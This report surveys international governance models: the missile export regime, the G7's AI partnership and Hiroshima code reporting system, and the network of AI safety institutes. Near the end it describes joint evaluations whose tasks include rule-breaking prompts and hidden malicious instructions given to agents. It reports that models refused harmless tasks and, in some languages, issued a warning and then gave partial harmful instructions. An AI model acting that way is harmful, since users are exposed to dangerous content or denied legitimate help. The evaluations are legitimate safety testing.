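Germany tells the other members when it refuses a licence. If France has already refused the same sale, Germany has to consult France before approving it. This "no-undercut" rule protects firms in strict countries from losing orders to firms in lax ones, and stops a buyer from trying one supplier after another. But Germany can still approve the sale after consulting, because the MTCR's guidelines leave the decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International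 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that members of these regimes report refusals to one another but approvals only in some cases.

Nobody checks whether members follow the guidelines. When one government doubts another's decision, the two talk privately. The regime has no equivalent of the task force's mutual evaluations.

### Thirty-five members and a contact point in Paris

The regime has no treaty or secretariat. The French foreign ministry distributes the regime's papers and hosts monthly meetings of embassy staff. A different member normally takes the chair each year and hosts the plenary, which decides everything by consensus, including who may join.

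Membership grew quickly as the Cold War ended, from seven states in 1987 to thirty-two by 1998. Since then members have admitted only South Korea in 2001, Bulgaria in 2004 and India in 2016. Candidates need a working export control system, and teams from four member states visit them. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, which the regime had once targeted, joined between 1993 and 1995. The founders thus turned several suppliers and would-be missile makers into participants, much as the task force did with Russia and Israel.

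Unanimity also lets members block applicants over unrelated disputes. Italy vetoed India's application in October 2015 because India had arrested two Italian servicemen, and India joined the following June after the two governments reached a deal. China applied in 2004, but some members doubted its control over its exporters, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still describes the application as under review. Nine EU countries, including Estonia and Cyprus, are also waiting. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, calls the blockage "longstanding" but does not name the members responsible.

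Non-member states can adopt the guidelines on their own. Since 2014 the regime has recognised some of them as "adherents", who receive briefings on changes to the control list and can meet the chair. Only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have become adherents. Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia are also candidates for full membership, and Kazakhstan called joining a foreign policy priority in 2009. Far more countries apply the list without being adherents. EU law requires all twenty-seven member states to apply it, including the nine that the regime has not admitted.

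### Who punishes a breach

The guidelines faced their first test within a year. In the winter of 1987–88 it became known that many West European firms were helping Argentina build the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland, which were not yet members, were helping too. In July 1988 American intelligence reported that the project was to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Members made the Condor the priority of their first policy meeting, in September, but only national prosecutors and licensing offices could act against the firms. The United States also had trouble applying controls. In January 1989 a Pentagon official said he had spent two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control propellant mixers.

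Congress passed a law that lets the United States government bar foreign companies that trade in controlled missile technology from American contracts and export licences. The law generally exempts sales approved by a government that follows the regime's guidelines, which gives other states a reason to join or adhere. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and lifted them after China promised to follow the guidelines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) dates that promise to 1992.

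China still sold missiles, and Bowen lists those sales among the regime's main controversies in its first decade. American sanctions work on companies that need American customers or components, but they have little effect on a North Korean arms exporter. They also depend on one government, which can waive them when it wants something else from the other country. A grey listing, by contrast, works through thousands of banks that make their own decisions. American export controls on AI chips are closer to the missile case because a government has to impose and enforce them.

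### Whether the regime slowed the spread of missiles

Most specialists think the regime slowed the spread of missiles. Bowen concluded in 1997 that it had slowed proliferation dramatically by making missiles more expensive and politically awkward to develop. Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and also found that the regime had slowed their spread. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* lists eight countries whose programmes the regime is credited with hindering, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Libya and South Korea.

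Nearly every success attributed to the regime has another plausible cause. Former Warsaw Pact states gave up missiles while they were trying to join NATO and the EU. Iraq lost its longer-range missiles through defeat in 1991 and the UN inspections that followed, and Libya gave up its programme in a bargain with Washington and London in 2003. Alberque and Wright acknowledge that diplomatic and economic pressure helped in the cases they credit to the regime. A comparison of missile stocks over time, like Knox's, cannot easily separate the regime's effect from these influences, because the regime grew fastest in the years when the Cold War ended.

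Export controls seem to delay a missile programme for as long as it depends on the countries that apply them. Argentina's rocket depended on European firms, and the project ended. North Korea and Iran, the two main exceptions, could get parts elsewhere and kept going. An Iranian missile paraded in 2017 was probably derived from a North Korean design with Soviet origins, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. In Pikayev's (2001) view, the two countries' launches in 1998 had already exposed the system's inadequacy. Mistry makes a stronger claim in *Beyond the MTCR*, arguing that the regime can weaken a government's resolve for a while but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles.

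The regime's record is worst for cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. Three states had them in 1987, and by 2021 Alberque and Wright counted twenty-three states and one armed group. Since then the technology has become cheaper and easier to buy, so the controls constrain fewer buyers.

### A cartel of suppliers, and the forums open to everyone

Some states outside the regime call it a cartel. Its members keep and improve their own missiles while denying them to others, and they trade among themselves. The United States supplied Britain with Trident missiles, for example, and in 2021 it lifted its last limits on South Korean missile development. China has told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the export control regimes restrict developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes, and several developing states have made the same complaint.

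Members reply that the guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes and that membership gives nobody a right to buy. The MTCR states that the guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and exports to outsiders. This answers the charge on paper, and members do give up sales, which cartels seldom do, but the practice is closer to what the critics describe. Some members have a similar suspicion. When Brazil took the chair in 2023, it promised to seek a balance between control and the right to develop technology for legitimate purposes, particularly in space.

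In 1999 the regime's members began drafting a code of conduct on ballistic missiles, and in 2001 they separated it from the regime so that all states could help negotiate it. More than seventy countries attended the first session, in France, and more than ninety the second, in Spain. The participants launched the Hague Code of Conduct in November 2002, and well over a hundred states have subscribed. Subscribers give notice of launches and publish yearly declarations about their programmes, but the code bans nothing. It was much easier to join than to use against a proliferator, and China, Iran and North Korea have stayed outside.

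The regime's list has had more effect at the UN Security Council. When the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006 and on Iran that December, it used the list to define the missile technology that states could not supply to either country. The resolutions legally bound all UN members. China, whose application the regime had failed to approve two years earlier, voted for both. It had no part in writing the list but accepted it because it was precise and ready to use. Alberque and Wright attribute that precision to the small number of members, which allows their technical experts to work in great detail.

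The list is binding in this way only for the countries under sanctions. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, but it does not require states to use the regime's list. The Council's sanctions on Iran lapsed in stages, then returned in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections.

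### A stalled plenary and an American exception

Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided the members, who include both countries. The 2022 and 2023 plenaries ended without an agreed public statement, and members then could not agree on a new chair. According to the EEAS, this dispute prevented any plenary in 2025. As of July 2026, the MTCR's official list showed no plenary since November 2023, and Brazil was still the chair.

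Some technical work has continued, though the only change when members amended the list in April 2024 was a note on iron alloys. The EU has stopped waiting for the various export control regimes to agree. In September 2025 it added to its own list emerging technologies that some of its members already controlled nationally because the regimes had not agreed to control them. A secretariat could not have broken the deadlock over the chair, but it could have kept the work going and called meetings.

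The United States has loosened its own commitment. The large drones it wanted to sell fall under Category I, along with long-range missiles. From 2017 it proposed that members treat slower drones as Category II, but it never won consensus, despite revising the proposal several times. On 24 July 2020 the State Department announced that the government would unilaterally use its "national discretion" to treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour as Category II (Ortagus 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*). The Biden administration kept the policy.

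In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft, which the regime has never covered. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than a hundred MQ-9s, a large armed drone. An American official said the aim was to avoid ceding the market to Türkiye and China.

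The United States still uses the list. According to Steptoe, an American law firm, an August 2026 Commerce Department rule made many short-endurance drones easier to export but kept missile controls on drones that can fly at least 300 km. Washington also still uses the 1987 thresholds, but large military drones that meet them no longer face a presumption of refusal.

Nothing in the regime could stop this. The consensus rule kept Washington from changing the text, but it did not let the other members control what Washington did next. The Basel III delay had a similar cause, since the largest member's choice again mattered more than the agreed rule.

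The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones, although an Emirati official denied it. If the reports are right, defenders of the change can reasonably argue that American restraint was losing American firms orders without keeping large drones from buyers. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as welcome but insufficient and calls for a fundamental rethink of the presumption against spreading missiles.

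Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could legitimise a later one for conventionally armed missiles, which armies are also using more and more. The guidelines would let any other member claim the same discretion.

China, at least, has not loosened its own rules in response. In October 2026 it announced new licensing requirements, effective from 18 November, for certain drones, engines and autopilots. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. China is also a leading supplier of drone parts, so the licences give it leverage over foreign buyers, and it can decide on each licence without consulting any member of the regime.

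## The G7's own AI bodies: the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima Process

The G7's Global Partnership on AI, which opened in 2020, brought governments and outside experts together to study the technology. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Neither required any government to change a law, so both started with less authority than the missile regime had.

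### The panel that became a partnership

G7 ministers proposed international governance of AI at a meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016. Two years later, Canada and France presented a specific plan for an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments.

According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from an American think tank, every G7 member except the United States backed the plan for an AI panel at the 2019 summit in Biarritz. Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed from "panel" to "partnership" because the Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel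 on Climate Change. The Americans also supported hosting the secretariat at the OECD and suggested that the partnership build on the OECD's AI Principles, which governments had adopted in 2019.

The partnership's fifteen founding members were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. India and South Korea, which had waited two decades to join the task force, were in the partnership from the start. By 2024 it had twenty-nine members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

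### Experts without a standard

The Global Partnership's expert working groups researched subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the groups, while the OECD housed the secretariat. Canada and France therefore controlled nearly all the substantive work, and other members had no clear way to contribute to it.

The experts and governments also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that officials with formal mandates should make the rules, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted the partnership to supply practical tools for carrying out the resulting policies. As a result, the partnership never set a standard of its own. The closest it had was the OECD's principles, and it had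 no procedure for checking whether its members followed them.

The research centres in Montreal and Paris also got little money from abroad, because a government cannot easily pay for another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went as a result. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

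The partnership produced little that anyone used, and Brookings blames this "dearth of useful outputs" on confusion over its purpose. Meanwhile the OECD's own experts wrote a definition of AI, devised a scheme for classifying AI systems and began tracking AI incidents, and specialists who wanted practical results went to work with them. Brookings considers the growth in membership, rather than any of its research, the partnership's most demonstrable success. Governments consult the climate panel's reports when they negotiate climate agreements. No comparable negotiation on AI was under way, so even excellent reports from the partnership would have had few official readers.

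### Absorption into the OECD

The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to an OECD concept note (2024), members spent that year negotiating a replacement. They agreed on a merger, which the partnership and the OECD announced in New Delhi in July 2024. The partnership kept its name and, according to the OECD (2024), initially included forty-four countries.

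Membership has since reached forty-six countries and the EU. Eight of those countries are outside the OECD, and China is not a member. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a candidate must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it is actively promoting responsible AI, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. Fees from all forty-six countries would total €920,000 a year, far below the minimum that Brookings suggests, so the partnership needs the OECD's wider budget to survive.

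The partnership had no rules to comply with, so comparing compliance before and after the merger cannot show whether it lost authority. But the merger gave the partnership's experts regular access to officials who write policy, which they had lacked. The OECD's working party on AI governance is now part of the same structure, so a good report can lead to an OECD recommendation.

On balance, the merger let the partnership survive, and it had little authority to lose. Canada and France gave up their hope of leading an independent institution, but that hope had been unrealistic since 2020, when the larger governments kept control of policy. France's president evidently thinks the result falls short. At the end of the 2026 G7 summit, he called the partnership "an initial structure" and said that governments must now go further (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026).

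The expert community continues, with a third centre in Tokyo. An expert workshop there drew more than 170 people from forty-one countries, according to the ITU Association of Japan (2025). Government agencies supplied the largest group, 44%. The merged partnership's OECD work plan includes a policy toolkit for non-member countries and the partnership's most visible task, running the Hiroshima Process reporting system.

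### A code for companies

Japan started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, after G7 leaders meeting in the city called for talks on generative AI. Within the year the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and an International Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code's eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing a system's capabilities and limits, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. These commitments apply to companies, which are free to ignore them. Governments promised only to encourage the code's use, so no government can be in breach of it.

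As G7 president in 2024, Italy took up the question of whether companies were following the code. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the members asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor the code's "voluntary application". The OECD tested a questionnaire with twenty organisations in ten countries, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* records, and opened the reporting system to everyone on 7 February 2025.

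To take part, a company fills in a form on the OECD's website. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing among the form's subjects. The company mostly answers by describing, in its own words, its methods and who is responsible for them. The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages the company to update them every year.

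The OECD replaced the first questionnaire in May 2026. Version 2.0 has different questions for companies that train models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. It is also shorter and simpler for small firms, and it covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (OECD, 2026).

The OECD warns readers that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit, and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. But when the G7 completed the system in December 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described it in its *News & Updates* as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance". In practice, each company assesses itself and nobody checks the answers, though readers can compare the results.

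The task force also started with self-assessment, but that same year some members volunteered to be evaluated by the others. The Hiroshima system is nearly two years old and has no peer evaluation. Government testers could check companies' reports, which would address the companies' fair objection to rivals inspecting their trade secrets. The AI safety institutes already test some of these companies' models but have no formal role in checking the reports.

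### Who reports and who stays away

The OECD's public table listed sixty reports by the end of November 2026, twenty-five from the first cycle and thirty-five from the second.

| Home country of the organisation | 2025 cycle | 2026 cycle, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Ten French organisations reported for the first time, which matches the overall increase of ten. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, which founded the process, supplied the most reports in the first cycle. Participation probably depends a good deal on which government is recruiting.

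Only sixteen of the twenty-five organisations that reported in the first cycle have reported again. More than fifty organisations pledged in May to use the new version, and about twenty of them had published a report six months later. Amazon and SoftBank made the pledge but have not reported again. Mistral, France's best-known model developer, also made the pledge and has never published a report.

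Among the leading developers of frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported in both cycles. Google almost certainly has too, since the OECD's table has an unnamed American entry in each cycle and its 2025 analysis lists Google among the respondents. Microsoft has also reported twice. Meta and xAI have never reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. The 2026 list also includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

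Wider participation is therefore weak evidence of growing authority. The G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced systems, and only a handful of the thirty-five organisations train such systems. Accounts from other organisations may still be useful, as when a transport operator reassures its passengers by explaining how it uses AI. The newcomers are mostly firms that build on or use other companies' models, and this is more likely to continue because the OECD designed Version 2.0 to attract small and medium-sized firms.

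The OECD published its first study of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the study found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the evidence was self-reported and came only from companies that had chosen to take part. A second study will draw on the reports that organisations submitted by 1 September 2026.

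Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, considers the flexibility of the free format one of the system's greatest assets, because it lets very different organisations take part, but also a source of limitations. G7 ministers seem to have found the reports hard to understand. In December 2025 they encouraged the OECD to provide guidance that would help users "easily understand the published reports" (G7 (2025)).

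A company changing its practice because of the code would be a stronger sign of authority. So far, the system mainly records what companies were already doing. In the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) action plan, for example, Anthropic's contribution consists of its existing safety publications and economic research, and the company describes its Hiroshima report as a way to report on its own safety policy.

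The reports would have more force if banks or government departments refused to buy AI from companies that had not reported. Those companies would lose business, much as a bad country risk score makes it harder to keep a correspondent account. The G7 has hoped for something like this, as its leaders said in 2025 that trust gives "assurance to customers". But Meta and xAI have not taken part, and neither has faced any obvious commercial penalty.

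### Supporting the spirit of the process

Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines in *Supporters* as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. The group had forty-nine member countries and regions, most of them OECD members, when Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced it in Paris in May 2024 (CFISS, *Shaping Global AI Governance*). By August 2026 it had sixty-nine countries and the EU, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*).

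Joining commits a government to very little. It does not have to apply the code to its companies or report on what they do. The table compares the government's position with that of two kinds of member elsewhere.

| | Friends Group country | Member of the Global Partnership on AI | Member of a FATF regional affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | The spirit of the process | The OECD's recommendation on AI, with annual dues | The task force's Recommendations |
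| Who examines it | Nobody | Existing members, when it applies | Experts from other countries, repeatedly |
| Its say over the rules | None over the code | A voice in the partnership's decisions, which members take by consensus | Consultation, but no part in the task force's final decision |
| If it does nothing | No consequence | No set penalty | Possible grey listing |

The group has met twice in person. Thirty-four of its sixty-six members took part in the second meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, nine of them at ministerial level, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They agreed on a voluntary action plan for the year, mostly workshops, seminars and web pages. Companies and other organisations can take part as partners, and there were fifty-two by October.

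Much of the plan restates what the partners already do. The software company Autodesk, for instance, reports that it has published more than forty AI transparency cards. Some items could matter more. SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Singapore and Japan are comparing the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If they find the two compatible, a company could use one set of procedures for both, and governments in the region would have a practical reason to care what the code contains.

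G7 governments have not yet accepted any checks under the Hiroshima Process themselves, so they are badly placed to ask Friends to do so. The task force's first affiliate, by contrast, existed to apply rules the task force was already enforcing among its own members. Japan could still argue that a loose circle is a sensible beginning, since the task force's affiliates took years to adopt its evaluation method, and a country that has attended workshops for several years may accept duties more readily.

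### Kananaskis in 2025

Canada's presidency focused more on using AI than on controlling it. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement, *AI for Prosperity*, about adoption by public services and small firms, energy supply, and help for developing countries. It presented the Hiroshima Process as a source of tools for building trust among small businesses and their customers. The leaders also promised to "raise awareness" of the reporting system. Canada launched a new G7 network to spread AI in government, but no similar network to monitor AI developers.

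The ministers who met in Montréal that December took the same approach. They published a toolkit for small firms that use AI and noted interest in the "continued uptake" of the reporting system. None of this weakened the process or gave companies a new reason to report.

### The Evian lunch

France's G7 presidency was more supportive at first. On 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers commended the revised reporting system as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessments more consistent (G7 (2026)). They also welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries.

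Two weeks later, on 12 June, the American government barred all non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had to suspend both models for every customer. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

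The G7 leaders met in Evian a few days after the order, and on 17 June they had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the heads of smaller firms from the other G7 countries, including Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counted it as the second formal session between G7 leaders and private companies at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

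Access to American models had by then become a main subject of the summit's talks on AI. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. The scheme would let Washington withhold a benefit from those who do not meet its conditions, which the Hiroshima Process has never been able to do. But the United States would set those conditions alone unless the other members could negotiate a share in writing them.

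None of the nine statements the leaders adopted at Evian was devoted to AI. They dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They gave finance ministers and central bank governors the job of discussing the risks with supervisors and companies, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process.

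This may only reflect how the statement was drafted, since it was about the economy and the digital ministers had praised the process less than three weeks earlier. But when frontier AI became urgent, the leaders turned to officials who already supervise banks and handle cyber-attacks. Those officials have legal powers at home, while the Hiroshima Process has only a questionnaire. An order from Washington had also just shown that one government could decide who may use a frontier model anywhere in the world, and, as with American drone exports, that government's decision outweighed anything the club had agreed.

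Macron announced that the members would build a platform for democracies to cooperate on AI risks and write common standards. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, points out that the G7's approach excludes China. That makes agreement easier but leaves out the country with the strongest developers outside the United States.

### What the ministers agreed in October

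G7 digital ministers discussed frontier models online on 20 October. They invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the part of the meeting on protecting children, but limited the part on AI security to themselves and the OECD. 春夏冬 reports that France, as chair, issued a statement that was more specific about danger than the Kananaskis text. It named misuse for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

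The ministers preferred to use existing work, and named the Hiroshima reporting system, the safety institutes' network, the international standards bodies and the OECD's working party. They also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's four separate channels, which cover digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. They did not decide to create the group, but it remains an option.

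春夏冬 argues that this was a good result for Japan, because a new institution would have reopened the contest over design and leadership, while building on existing work keeps the Japanese process at the centre. The process has survived three changes of presidency, largely because Japan's communications ministry hosts the Friends Group's meetings and the OECD runs the reporting system, though neither can compel a company to take part.

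The United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, is home to most of the frontier developers that report under the Hiroshima Process and to the two most notable ones that don't, Meta and xAI. It could do more for the process than any other member just by pressing those two companies to report.

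## The international network of AI safety institutes

In October 2026, the G7 ministers chose to rely on existing bodies, including a network of ten government offices that test AI models. Most are AI safety institutes, though several have dropped "safety" from their names. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Time reported a year later that the two governments wanted their own technical staff to judge the most advanced models.

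The British institute (UK AISI) evaluated sixteen models in its first year. It asks a model hundreds of automated questions for a quick assessment and has specialists probe the model in realistic scenarios. It also measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

By May 2024 Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit. The EU and the United States had agreed that April to develop testing tools together, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A wider network made sense because developers sell the same few models in all these places. Governments that test them separately repeat one another's work and may publish conflicting results about the same model.

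On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to build the network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that the signatories "may" take, such as sharing information about models, exchanging tests and monitoring incidents, but does not commit them to any.

### How the network lost the word "safety"

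The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and lists four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The American hosts also hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency.

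Governments and donors pledged a little over $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. That total includes only one year of the Australian and South Korean pledges, and more than a third of it came from two philanthropies and a fund that AI developers support. None of it was budgeted for running the network. The largest pledge for the first year, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

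The new administration also changed the American institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it the job of improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute that February. The United States was interested in security before the renaming, since the San Francisco fact sheet had announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency among its members.

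After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the name reflects the members' changing priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not explain why "safety" was dropped, the change emphasized in MLex's trade press report, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The United States had dropped the word six months earlier, so a title built on measurement was probably the easiest for all ten members to accept.

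In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network, although the American institute had a different name and mission in November 2024. Claiming that role suggests that the administration does not want to leave.

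### The same ten members

The members in 2026 are the ten that met in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. No public rule seems to govern admission. Kenya became a founding member without having signed the Seoul statement, although Germany and Italy, which had signed it, did not. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US secretaries of commerce and state set the list in a September 2024 announcement.

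Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, which the government announced on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it began with a small core of staff from the cybersecurity and network regulators. It will have no regulatory powers. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany intends to join the network, but it was not among the members that met in July.

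India and China are also not members, although India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the members planned to meet. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three possible groups for writing safety standards. She rated the Seoul signatories high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. In her view, adding China would increase legitimacy somewhat but reduce speed, and the resulting group would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. She rated a group open to all high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

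China's absence from the network is less of an obstacle to testing than to agreement on the results. Members can test the leading Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help because anyone can download them. But they cannot expect Chinese developers to accept results from a method that no Chinese evaluator helped to design.

### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint tests, and in all of them they studied the method of testing more than the models.

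| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore on fraud and data leaks; Britain on cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two as agents in Singapore's part, two in Britain's |
| What the test covered | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Five kinds of harm in ten languages | Fraud and leaks in nine languages; hacking skills |
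| Main finding | Small differences in method can change the results | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents often failed, and AI judges often disagreed with people |

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to make a model break its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on the models, an AI judge graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safety scores in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English scores. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An AI judge that looks mainly for a refusal could easily miss such an answer, which is one reason the institutes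 concluded that AI judges still need human checks.

The third test gave agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were harmless but came with a hidden malicious instruction or risked exposing private data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. Not every failure was dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out.

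The differences between languages are also uncertain. English had a pass rate of about 40% across the two models, against an overall average of about 35%. The English figure is based on 312 results, so chance alone could move it by about five points either way, which is as large as the gap. Seah and colleagues therefore rely more on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

The AI judges disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could check the Kiswahili results, but no Indian institute was there to check the Telugu and Hindi results.

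Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each institute did in the three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran and scored them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot fully explain this. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

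The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test by the whole network. Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up to the third test by Singapore and South Korea, which used twelve routine office tasks to study how agents leak data when nobody is attacking them.

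### The first best practice document

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement about testing and five open questions. The points are general. For instance, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should state their objectives and make their methods repeatable. A fuller document followed in July, when the members met in Seoul.

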